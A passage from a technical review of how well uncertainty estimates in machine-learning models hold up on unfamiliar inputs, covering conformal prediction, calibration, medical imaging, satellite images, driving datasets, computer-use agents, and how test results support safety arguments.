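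Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining was appropriate there because the calibration data included no measured prediction errors from the region where the model had to predict. But the method's near-95% coverage on most datasets is not evidence that it can predict in unfamiliar conditions. Someone still has to decide what to do with the inputs it abstained on.

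The intervals that the method does return can also be wrong. On the concrete data, it returned intervals for about eight inputs in each run, and only 67% of them contained the true value. The true density ratio is infinite for concrete older than any in the source data, but the classifier that estimates the weights always gives a finite value. If that value is small enough, the method returns an interval even though it has no relevant calibration data.

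The effective sample size is not a reliable sign of this, because it measures how evenly the weight is spread over the calibration examples and leaves out the weight of the new input. On the concrete data, the method abstained far more often under hard shift than under soft shift, yet the effective sample size was larger under hard shift.

### Why the weights miss conditional shift

As in weighted cross-validation, the weights depend only on the inputs, so conditional shift does not change them. Suppose the calibration errors were normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the 95% interval extends $1.96\sigma$ on either side. If a sensor's ageing adds a constant error of $\sigma$ without changing the distribution of its readings, coverage falls to 83%, while the weights, the effective sample size and the abstention rate stay the same.

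In the benchmark's two datasets with conditional shift, the weighted method covered 97% of the jet-engine inputs and 95% of the air-quality inputs that it answered. The guarantee does not explain this high coverage, because it assumes that the relation between input and output stays the same. A larger change in that relation could have reduced coverage without making the method abstain more often.

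Detecting such a change requires correct answers from the new conditions. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking coverage as new measurements arrive and investigating if it drops. The paper does not establish how often this would raise false alarms, and a drop in coverage does not show which kind of shift caused it. The air-quality sensor's coverage fell early and stayed low, so comparing its intervals with a reference instrument during the first weeks of winter could have revealed the problem.

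### How far the benchmark's results apply

The benchmark is a preprint with only seven datasets. Three come from simulators and one from tests of model yachts in a towing tank. Only the air-quality data follow a real device in use over time. A different threshold for any dataset could have made the test milder or more severe. The researchers also limited training to 3,000 rows and used networks with two hidden layers, which are far smaller than those used for images or language.

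The range of 40% to 75% is therefore not an estimate of coverage elsewhere. Some explanations apply more widely because they follow from how the methods work. For example, any ordinary decision tree predicts a constant beyond its last split, and no calibration set can measure errors in a region it does not include.

### Calibration on expected inputs can make matters worse

Developers often correct an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with errors on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such corrections work on unfamiliar materials. They trained models to predict crystal properties after removing every compound that contained fluorine, then used the fluorine compounds as unexpected inputs. They repeated the test with iron.

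Fluorine was a much harder test than iron. When a network predicted the energy needed to form a compound, its average error rose from 0.037 to 0.064 electronvolts per atom for the iron compounds and from 0.036 to 1.091 for the fluorine compounds. The researchers then corrected the uncertainties in two ways, by multiplying them by a factor and by adjusting them with a neural network. Both corrections were fitted to in-distribution errors.

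Calibration sometimes improved on expected (ID) inputs and worsened on unexpected (OOD) ones, and sometimes did the reverse. For the formation energy of fluorine compounds, the neural network almost eliminated miscalibration on ID data, but the simpler correction generalized slightly better to OOD data. Random forests and boosted trees showed similar trends, so Dale and colleagues do not attribute the problem to one type of model.

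The same correction can help or harm. For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on in-distribution (ID) data and 0.5 on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

| | Stated ID uncertainty | Correction | Stated OOD uncertainty | Coverage of 95% OOD intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious on ID data | 0.10 | Halve | 0.4, then 0.2 | 88%, then 57% |
| Too confident on ID data | 0.025 | Double | 0.2, then 0.4 | 57%, then 88% |

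Both corrections are exactly right for in-distribution (ID) data. The first removes excess uncertainty that had partly made up for the larger errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The second increases uncertainty, which OOD data also happen to need.

The engineering benchmark contains cases like the second. LightGBM's quantile intervals were too narrow on source data, and conformal calibration raised their coverage there from 81% to 96%. Under hard shift, it raised coverage from 48% to 56%, which was still far too low.

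Dale and colleagues also used the uncertainties to choose which unfamiliar compounds to add to the training data. Choosing by calibrated uncertainty generally did no better than choosing at random at reducing the amount of data needed. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor cannot improve the choice, because the compounds stay in the same order.

### Six classifiers with known probabilities

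In real data, nobody knows the true probability of each class for a given input. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser avoided this problem by generating points on a plane from known formulas in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025). They trained classifiers to separate two classes on two main datasets, where most points lay within about 20 or 30 units of the centre. The unexpected inputs lay 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

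The comparison covered six methods. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network estimates the amount of evidence for each class. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of each class across the plane. The measure of uncertainty was the standard deviation of the class probability.

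All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay. Far from that data, most of the neural methods gave one class a probability close to 1, with an uncertainty close to 0. Evidential deep learning was less consistent, with probabilities scattered around 0.9 on one dataset. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty. The mixture model also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities moved towards 1 as the training set grew, perhaps because of numerical errors.

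Changing the networks' settings did not solve the problem. Some settings produced higher uncertainty far from the data but generally worse results on expected inputs, so a developer using cross-validation would have tended to reject those settings.

Grefsrud and colleagues explain why good calibration can conflict with caution where data are scarce. Suppose $s$ of $N$ observations at some point belong to class 1. A Bayesian estimate of the probability of that class is

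$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pulls the estimate more strongly towards 0.5. After 900 of 1,000 observations, the estimate is 0.900 with $\alpha=0$ and 0.899 with $\alpha=1$, so a calibration test could hardly tell them apart. After a single observation of class 1, the estimates are 1 and 0.67. Only $\alpha=0$ gives the right answer on average over repeated samples, but it also gives complete certainty after one observation.

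In the experiment, the Gaussian process and the mixture model gave probabilities too close to 0.5 at the edges of the test data, which made their calibration worse. On one dataset, the networks' confident probabilities at the edges almost matched the true ones. But when both classes came from the same distribution, the Gaussian process's uncertainty fell almost to zero everywhere as the training set grew. The researchers warn against generalising from such simple data, but the results show that models can be overconfident far from the data even on a simple task.

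### Why uncertainty levels off in ReLU classifiers

Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), proved that common uncertainty measures stop responding to distance in many ReLU classifiers. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and in each region its raw outputs are linear:

$$f(x)=Vx+a .$$

If one feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the raw outputs change at constant rates. The softmax function uses the differences between these outputs to compute probabilities. If the outputs for two classes are $0.5x$ and $0.2x$, the probability of the first class is 0.57 at $x=1$, 0.95 at $x=10$ and 0.9999 at $x=30$, and it hardly changes after that.

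The proof shows that the highest class probability, the entropy, the mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities between networks each approach a fixed value as the feature grows. This applies to single networks, dropout and ensembles, provided that the matrix $V$ in the final region has no zero entries for any of the networks, meaning that every raw output depends on every feature there.

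As a feature grows, a single network becomes completely certain of one class if the feature changes each class's output at a different rate. An ensemble's uncertainty can instead settle at a high value. If three of five networks become certain of class A and two of class B, the averaged probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however far the input moves. A threshold might flag such an input, but not if all five networks become certain of the same class, because they then no longer disagree.

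The assumption about $V$ can fail, for example where the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the direction of change. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's synthetic examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points were in a region where $V$ had a zero entry. They also found that an ensemble trained to have more varied members had smaller areas of constant uncertainty.

The proof does not cover categorical features or networks that use GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. It also applies only as a feature grows without limit. A scan from a new device has pixel values within a fixed range, so the theorem does not determine whether a classifier's uncertainty will rise for that scan.

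## Results in image classification, medicine and language-model agents

Researchers have compared uncertainty on expected and unexpected inputs most often with photographs, because they can corrupt or replace test images cheaply.

### Corrupted photographs and temperature scaling

Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty in an influential early paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They added five levels of noise, blur and other damage to test images and measured accuracy and calibration at each level. Every method's calibration got worse as the damage increased, and deep ensembles performed best overall.

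They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs $z_1,\dots,z_K$ by a single number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

If the raw outputs for two classes are 3 and 1, the probability of the first class is 0.88 at temperature $T=1$ and 0.73 at $T=2$, but the predicted class stays the same. Developers choose $T$ to fit held-out data from the training source, so the choice doesn't reflect unexpected inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2019 results as showing that temperature scaling worked on expected data but often failed under even moderate shift.

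### A simple score across many sources of failure

Good calibration does not guarantee that a method reliably scores its errors as more uncertain than its correct predictions, so Jaeger and colleagues measured failure detection directly. They compared 13 uncertainty scores on six image collections, including camera-trap photographs of animals and slides of human tissue. The unexpected images had one of 15 types of corruption, or belonged to new subclasses of known classes or to new classes.

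The probability of the chosen class did best overall. It was the best score or close to it on expected images and under every shift except new classes, whether taken from a single run or averaged over 50 dropout runs. The table compares the single-run version with the Mahalanobis score for a vision transformer (a large network pre-trained on ImageNet), using CIFAR-100 as the expected data. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

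| Test images | Class probability | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score did better on two of the three new-class sets and worse everywhere else. A developer who tested only on new classes might have chosen it for a system that would mostly receive blurred images or unfamiliar varieties of known objects.

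With a smaller network on the tissue slides, ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the correct class, did better than the class probability. Its AURC was 5.0 on expected slides and 132 on shifted ones, compared with 10.1 and 143 for the class probability. However, ConfidNet did worse on expected camera-trap photographs, with an AURC of 143 against 62.3 for the class probability.

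ConfidNet's developers reported that it beat dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as measured by the AUC for failure detection. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this ranking, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the better AURC, which reflects both failure detection and accuracy, on expected images. It scored 5.23 against ConfidNet's 5.32 on CIFAR-10, and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

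Dropout's advantage could disappear under shift. For the vision transformer on tissue slides, averaging over dropout runs lowered AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 on expected slides but raised it from 62.5 to 304 on shifted ones. Choosing by cross-validation would have selected the version with nearly five times the AURC on shifted slides. Some of the increase may come from additional errors rather than poorer ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

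Changing the classifier often helped more than changing the uncertainty score. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the smaller network had an AURC of 289 when the class probability was used as the uncertainty score. Dropout reduced this to 269, and switching to the vision transformer reduced it to 69. On expected images, the switch raised accuracy from 73% to 92%, but the failure-detection AUC rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. The transformer had fewer silent failures mainly because it made fewer errors.

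The experiment gave little support to the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information, the usual epistemic measure, should have done better on new classes, while the average entropy of the dropout runs, an aleatoric measure, should have done better on expected images. The average entropy was generally better on expected images, but mutual information was not generally better under shift.

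### Why a single network does better at one task

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package *probly* to compare 23 methods with an ordinary single network on ImageNet. They tested selective prediction, in which the model abstains on its most uncertain images, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images rejected. They also tested OOD detection, measured by AUC. The near OOD images came from unseen classes that resemble ImageNet's, and the far ones were textures and wildlife photographs.

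The table shows six of the methods, and higher values are better in every column. A credal method represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and the credal wrapper builds this set from an ensemble.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
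| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |

Six of the 23 methods beat the single network at selective prediction, but the best, the deep ensemble, led by only 0.008. The largest lead in far-OOD detection was 0.049.

The two scores have different ranges, which exaggerates the contrast. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of its inputs, a random ranking gives an accuracy-rejection area of $a$ on average, and a perfect ranking gives

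$$a\,(1-\ln a).$$

For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the area can therefore range from 0.80 to 0.98, and a lead of 0.008 is about 4% of that range. The ensemble's lead of 0.041 in far-OOD detection is about 8% of the range from 0.5 to 1. Relative to these ranges, the benefit is about twice as large for OOD detection, rather than five times as large as in the raw scores.

A plausible explanation is that the tasks require different information. Most errors on expected images involve confusing known classes, such as two similar breeds of dog, and a single network's class probabilities already reflect much of this uncertainty. An ensemble adds more information on images of textures or unknown species, where its members' predictions may differ.

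A method can also do well at selective prediction but be useless for OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the expected data, an ensemble whose members share part of one network scored 0.994 for selective prediction, slightly better than the single network's 0.993. Its far-OOD AUC was 0.498, no better than guessing, while the single network's was 0.912.

Hofman and colleagues tested selective prediction only on expected images, so their benchmark does not show which method catches the most errors on unexpected ones. Jaeger and colleagues also tested this on unexpected images, and found the class probability hard to beat unless the classes were new. A hospital that expects a new scanner therefore has less reason to adopt a specialised OOD detector than one that expects new diseases.

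### Satellite images under cloud

The class probability can be a poor warning even when other uncertainty estimates rarely outperform it. Lehmann and colleagues tested it on satellite and aerial images with 16 image-processing networks, of which eight were trained on such images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features for each of four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

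The table gives averages over the 16 networks as the cloud thickened. Excess AURC measures only how badly confidence ranks the errors.

| Cloud level | Accuracy | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.187 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.201 |

At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, so no classifier could be very accurate. A good uncertainty estimate would still have shown that the predictions were unreliable, but nearly all the models became overconfident. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest, but this gain fell to about zero under the most severe corruption.

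Temperature scaling hardly changed the calibration error on cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues chose $T$ using 400 clean images. At cloud level 3, the average calibration error of the networks trained on satellite and aerial images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For the networks trained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251. The calibration error on clean images was only 0.03 to 0.04 before scaling, so there was little to correct and $T$ probably stayed close to 1. The cloudy images required a much larger $T$, which could not be estimated from the clean images.

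Ensembles helped somewhat at level 3, but not reliably. For the Prithvi network, an ensemble lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at level 3 and raised it by 0.027 at level 5. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that ensembles hold up best. Each ensemble here consisted of five simple classifiers using the same fixed features, so its members could differ much less than five separately trained networks.

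A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A developer who tested only on expected data would have rejected the more cautious method, as in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment with known probabilities.

A network's calibration on clean images was also a poor predictor of its calibration on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by calibration error on clean images and again at cloud level 3. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.39.

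The researchers suggest that some networks stayed confident on corrupted images because their internal features changed too little. The networks trained on satellite and aerial images averaged about 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means that corruption left the arrangement of the features unchanged, while those trained on photographs averaged about 0.61. Yet the features of the satellite and aerial group had lost just as much of the information needed for the task. In that group, about 14% of test images had a large change in features and a wrong prediction made with confidence above 90%, compared with 6% in the photograph group. The evidence is only correlational, and one network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident. The groups also differ in network design and size, so the training images may not be the cause.

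### Unfamiliar lung scans

In medicine, the group that had tested silent failures on Covid-19 lung scans in 2021 extended its experiment. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, trained a segmentation network on 160 CT scans and kept 39 from the same collection as the expected test set. They used four kinds of unexpected scan:

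- 70 lung scans from two other public datasets
- the 39 expected test scans with artificial image faults or changes in size, angle and position
- 100 scans from their own hospital, half from Covid-19 patients and half mostly from patients with similar-looking diseases
- scans of the spleen and colon, as if someone had uploaded the wrong examination

They flagged a scan when its uncertainty was higher than that of 95% of the training scans. The table gives the percentage of unexpected scans that each estimate failed to flag. Their own estimate is the feature distance from their 2021 study. The estimate in the last column is the variation between predictions for flipped copies of the scan.

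| Unexpected scans | Distance | Class probability | Dropout | Flipped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other lung datasets | 4 | 84 | 79 | 77 |
| Artificial image faults | 45 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| Changed size, angle or position | 24 | 89 | 99 | 72 |
| Own hospital, Covid-19 | 14 | 42 | 58 | 32 |
| Own hospital, other patients | 18 | 62 | 90 | 28 |
| Spleen | 7 | 85 | 68 | 29 |
| Colon | 0 | 81 | 66 | 37 |

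These are rates of missed OOD scans, not missed failures. González and colleagues define a failure as a Dice score below 0.6 and plot the failures, but do not report what share each estimate flagged. On the other lung datasets, only the distance estimate flagged all the failures. Among the scans with artificial faults, it missed several failures, mostly where the faults were mild. Some of the 45% of scans it did not flag were harmless, because the network still segmented many mildly altered scans well.

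The distance estimate was also a poor guide to segmentation quality within a group. It gave similar uncertainty to both groups from the hospital, although the segmentations were much worse for the patients without Covid-19. As in 2021, it flagged many unfamiliar scans that the network had segmented well, and it also missed familiar ones that the network had segmented badly.

Setting the threshold on training scans caused extra false alarms. The published error rates imply that the distance estimate flagged about 13% of the expected test scans instead of the intended 5%. With another type of network, it flagged every scan from the two other lung datasets, but also about 74% of the expected ones. Setting the threshold on separate validation scans would probably have avoided many of these false alarms.

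On MRI scans, the other estimates gave inconsistent results from one organ to another, even with the same type of network and scan. In segmentation of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, the class probability missed none of the unexpected scans and dropout missed all of them. For the prostate, the class probability missed 82% and dropout 2%. The distance estimate missed none in either task.

### How radiotherapy researchers test their models

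Few medical studies use as many unexpected datasets as the one above. Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, reviewed 56 studies published between 2015 and January 2024. Half were about outlining tumours or organs on scans. The table shows how the researchers in the 56 studies validated and tested their models.

| Practice | Share of studies |
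|---|---|
| Validated on a separate dataset | 40% |
| Validated by cross-validation | 30% |
| Did not state how they validated | 30% |
| Tested on a separate set from a single source | 55% |
| Tested on several external datasets | 7% |

The figures describe tests of the models in general, so even the four or so studies in the 7% may not have compared uncertainty between expected and unexpected patients. Yet failure detection made up 60% of the reported uses of uncertainty, and only a few studies looked at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

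The test sets were also small, with a median of 25 patients. If a model fails on 10% of patients, a set that size contains only two or three failures, too few to show whether an uncertainty estimate detects most of them. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method, making up 32% of the methods reported, even though it missed most of the unfamiliar lung scans in the Covid-19 study.

### What counts as expected for a language model

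The lung researchers could define expected inputs because they had the training scans. The developers of most commercial language models do not publish their training data, so an evaluator cannot check whether a question comes from the same source as that data. A public test may have been in the training data, and the model may then have memorised the answers. Even a question on an obscure subject may closely match a web page the model trained on.

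Evaluators can write questions about private documents or about events that happened after the model's training ended. These questions are less likely to have appeared in the training data, but they can still resemble ones that did.

Expected inputs can also be defined by the calibration set, the examples used to set the threshold. The formula for the rate of false alarms only requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, whatever the model trained on. If a company sets its threshold on 1,000 customer questions about billing, new billing questions are expected and questions about employment law are unexpected. Comparing the two tests whether the threshold set on billing questions also works for law questions, but not whether the model trained on either subject.

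Language models also need different uncertainty estimates, because they can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy handles this by generating several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. If $q_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_g q_g \log q_g .$$

If five answers all name the same city in different words, the entropy is 0. If three name one city and two name another, it is 0.67. The entropy is also 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so entropy does not detect that error.

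### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software by clicking on the screen, so an undetected error can delete a file or send a message. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested single clicks. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns click coordinates, which are correct if they fall inside the target's box. For methods that compare repeated answers, they generated five clicks and grouped those within 50 pixels of one another.

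They ran 27 methods on four datasets with four open models, whose internal features and output probabilities they could inspect. They could use only eight methods with three commercial models, because the vendors do not provide this information. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 20% of the examples for calibration and 80% for testing.

To test whether methods that work well for one combination also work well for another, they ranked the methods by failure-detection AUC for each combination and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

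| Change | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Dataset, with the model POINTS-GUI-G | 0.90 to 0.97 for three pairs of datasets |
| Open model, with the dataset OSWorld-G | 0.69 to 0.87 for three pairs of models |
| Any change between open-model combinations | 0.71 on average (120 pairs) |
| From one open model to commercial models | 0.08 on average (12 pairs) |
| Any change between commercial-model combinations | 0.13 on average (66 pairs) |

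Changing the dataset affected the ranking least, although the top row contains the highest correlations in the benchmark and rankings for other models may be less stable. Changing the open model affected the ranking more. The ranking for an open model barely predicted the ranking for a commercial one, with a 95% confidence interval for the average correlation of −0.22 to 0.37.

The comparisons with commercial models are imprecise because they involve only eight methods. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.38.

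Moving from open to commercial models also changes both the model and the interface. Kumar and colleagues used the same eight methods on both kinds of model, so the low correlation must come from differences in how well those methods worked. Separately, the restricted interface rules out methods based on internal features, which had the highest AUC in 13 of the 16 combinations on the open models.

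Many of these methods train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal features. In every combination, the probe was trained on calibration examples from the same dataset as the test examples. The correlations therefore show whether the choice of method carries over to a new dataset, but not whether a probe trained on one dataset would catch errors on another. An agent working with unfamiliar software would need a probe that does.

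On the commercial models, the best method in six of the 12 combinations was a version of prompting the model to output its own confidence. The table gives the failure-detection AUC of one version.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| OSWorld-G | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| UI-Vision | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

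Gemini's stated confidence predicted its errors almost perfectly on ScreenSpot-V2 but only weakly on UI-Vision. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence was slightly worse than guessing at predicting its errors on OSWorld-G. An evaluator who tested only Gemini on ScreenSpot-V2 would have greatly overestimated how well stated confidence predicts errors.

Kumar and colleagues also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click, sized to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. Coverage on the open models was within one percentage point of 90%, but the circles were often too large to be useful, with radii between 833 and 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Scaling the circles by an uncertainty score made many of them smaller, in one case reducing the radius from 743 to 481 pixels, but coverage can fall when the test examples differ from the calibration examples.

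The same method was best at both detecting wrong clicks and ranking them by distance from the target in only two of the 16 open-model combinations. A developer who wants the agent to stop before a serious mistake therefore needs to test the ranking separately.

The benchmark covers single clicks, while real tasks often take many. If 2% of clicks are unflagged errors, and these are independent, a 20-click task has a 33% chance of containing at least one. In a real task, errors may depend on one another, since a wrong click can open a screen the agent would not otherwise have reached.

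## What a good result supports in a safety argument

A safety argument is a case, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Tests on expected and unexpected inputs give the developer an error rate for each set and the share of those errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. To work out how often missed errors will occur in use, the developer also needs to know how often unexpected inputs will occur.

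### Combining the two results

Let $p$ be the share of inputs in use that are unexpected, $e$ the error rate on a test set and $m$ the share of errors that the estimate does not flag. The silent-failure rate, which is the share of all inputs that get a wrong prediction and no flag, is

$$(1-p)\,e_{\text{ID}}\,m_{\text{ID}} + p\,e_{\text{OOD}}\,m_{\text{OOD}} .$$

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong on 5% of expected scans and 50% of unexpected ones, and the estimate misses 40% of the errors on expected scans and 30% on unexpected ones. An expected scan then has a 2% chance of a silent failure and an unexpected scan has a 15% chance. The estimate also flags some correct predictions, say 4% of them on expected scans and 30% on unexpected ones. For every 1,000 scans, the results are:

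| Unexpected scans | Silent failures | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 100 | 33 | 62 | 49 | 111 |
| 300 | 59 | 126 | 72 | 198 |

The model makes ten times as many errors on unexpected scans as on expected ones, so silent failures become more common as $p$ rises, even though the estimate catches a larger share of those errors. If the hospital can accept 40 silent failures per 1,000 scans, the model is good enough only while fewer than about 15% of scans are unexpected.

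The test does not measure $p$, because the evaluator decided how many unexpected scans to include, and that number is unrelated to how often they occur in a clinic. The evaluator can use past records to count the scans from each make of device, but can't know from them what the clinic will buy next year. If the clinic replaces its only scanner with an unfamiliar one, $p$ could rise from 0 to 1 in a day, and the silent-failure rate from 2% to 15%.

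### The cost of false alarms

A developer can always reduce silent failures by lowering the threshold, and a system that flags every input has none. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) warn that a detector that rejects too many in-distribution inputs would make a system "too passive". Their review covers 217 papers related to certification, a third party's written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. It describes two measures that together show this trade-off. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that get a confident wrong answer, which equals $e \cdot m$ on a single test set. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that get a confident right answer, so a system that flags every input scores 0 on both measures.

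False alarms can also lead to missed errors. A hospital with enough staff to review 70 scans in every 1,000 can handle the flags in the first row of the table, but not the 198 in the last. The formula counts every flagged error as caught, so it is too optimistic if reviewers are rushed. If they overlook 10% of the 126 flagged errors, about 13 more wrong diagnoses get through. Abstaining can itself be dangerous, since a car that stops whenever it is uncertain may cause a collision. A safety requirement therefore needs to limit abstentions as well as errors.

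### A driving test with explicit requirements

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) set both limits in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, which tests three networks that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian or another class. All three had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from mostly German cities. The uncertainty estimate was a Mahalanobis distance, computed for each pixel from the network's class probabilities rather than its internal features. The system rejects pixels whose distance is above a threshold.

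Risk was one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Coverage was the share of pixels that kept a prediction. For illustration, the researchers assumed that risk must be at most 15% and coverage at least 50%. The table shows how many pixels each network could still label once rejection had brought the risk down to 15%. The networks had not trained on either part of KITTI-360.

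| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet version | DeepLab, ResNet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360, first part (Karlsruhe) | 95% | 62% | 98% |
| KITTI-360, second part (Karlsruhe) | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | under 1% | under 1% | 43% |
| BDD100K (United States) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

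On the Cityscapes validation images, all three networks met both requirements by rejecting no more than 2% of pixels. On A2D2 and BDD100K, none did. The ResNet version of DeepLab narrowly failed on A2D2, where it would have passed with a risk limit of 15.24%. On BDD100K, the limit would have had to be 28.59%. PSPNet had the best overlap on Cityscapes, so a developer who tested only there would have chosen it over the network that did best on every other dataset. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because it removed correct pixels rather than wrong ones.

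These results are a best case because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image separately, which they acknowledge is infeasible in a moving car. A single fixed threshold could do worse. Some of the failures may have come from the data rather than the networks, since A2D2 divides some classes more finely and many BDD100K images have a different camera angle. Risk averaged over pixels is also a poor measure of the most serious errors, because a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels. Rejecting a pixel does not remove the hazard, and the researchers note that the vehicle still has to respond, for example by proceeding with caution.

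### How much a test without silent failures shows

Safety requirements are often much stricter than 15%, and rare failures need large test sets. If the true silent-failure rate is $\theta$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If 300 trials produce no silent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the silent failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be higher, but then there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no silent failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a silent failure. One silent failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

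The bound applies to the product $e \cdot m$, so it can make the uncertainty estimate look better tested than it is. If the model is wrong on only 30 of the 300 inputs and the estimate flags all 30, only those 30 inputs test whether it catches errors, and the upper bound on $m$ is 9.5%. If the model were wrong on half of another kind of input, an estimate that missed 9.5% of the errors would give a silent-failure rate of nearly 5%.

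The trials must also be independent draws from the inputs that the claim is about. Suppose the 300 inputs are images from three unfamiliar hospitals, 100 from each. Images from the same hospital share scanners, staff and a way of preparing patients. The 300 images can support a claim about more images from these three hospitals, but for a claim about moving to a new hospital, there are only three trials, one per hospital. If none of the three has a problem with silent failures, the upper bound on the share of hospitals with such a problem is $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. The evaluator would need 59 hospitals without a problem to bring that bound below 5%.

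For example, suppose 30% of hospitals use a device on which the model fails silently for one scan in 20. If evaluators choose three hospitals at random, there is a 34% chance that none of the three uses the device, and all 300 images could then look fine. In practice the choice is rarely random, because evaluators use the hospitals that agree to share data.

Large datasets can have the same weakness. The two KITTI-360 parts in the driving study contain more than 61,000 images, but all of them come from Karlsruhe, so they test only one change of city. Successive images are also alike, since 300 images at 30 frames per second cover only ten seconds of driving. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot's inputs during a long task are not independent, so an evaluator has to allow for correlation over time.

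### Inputs that no test set represents

Even 59 hospitals would only test changes that occur among those hospitals. Critics object that no finite test set can represent every unexpected input. Tambon and colleagues found that an OOD detector's measured performance depends heavily on which OOD samples the evaluator chose, with no theoretical guarantee about how many others the detector will miss. They conclude that such tests provide strong empirical evidence at best, and that this is insufficient for safety-critical systems. Their review covers work up to 2020, but later results also depended on the choice of samples. For example, the feature-distance estimate for lung scans missed far more of the scans with artificial faults than of those from other datasets.

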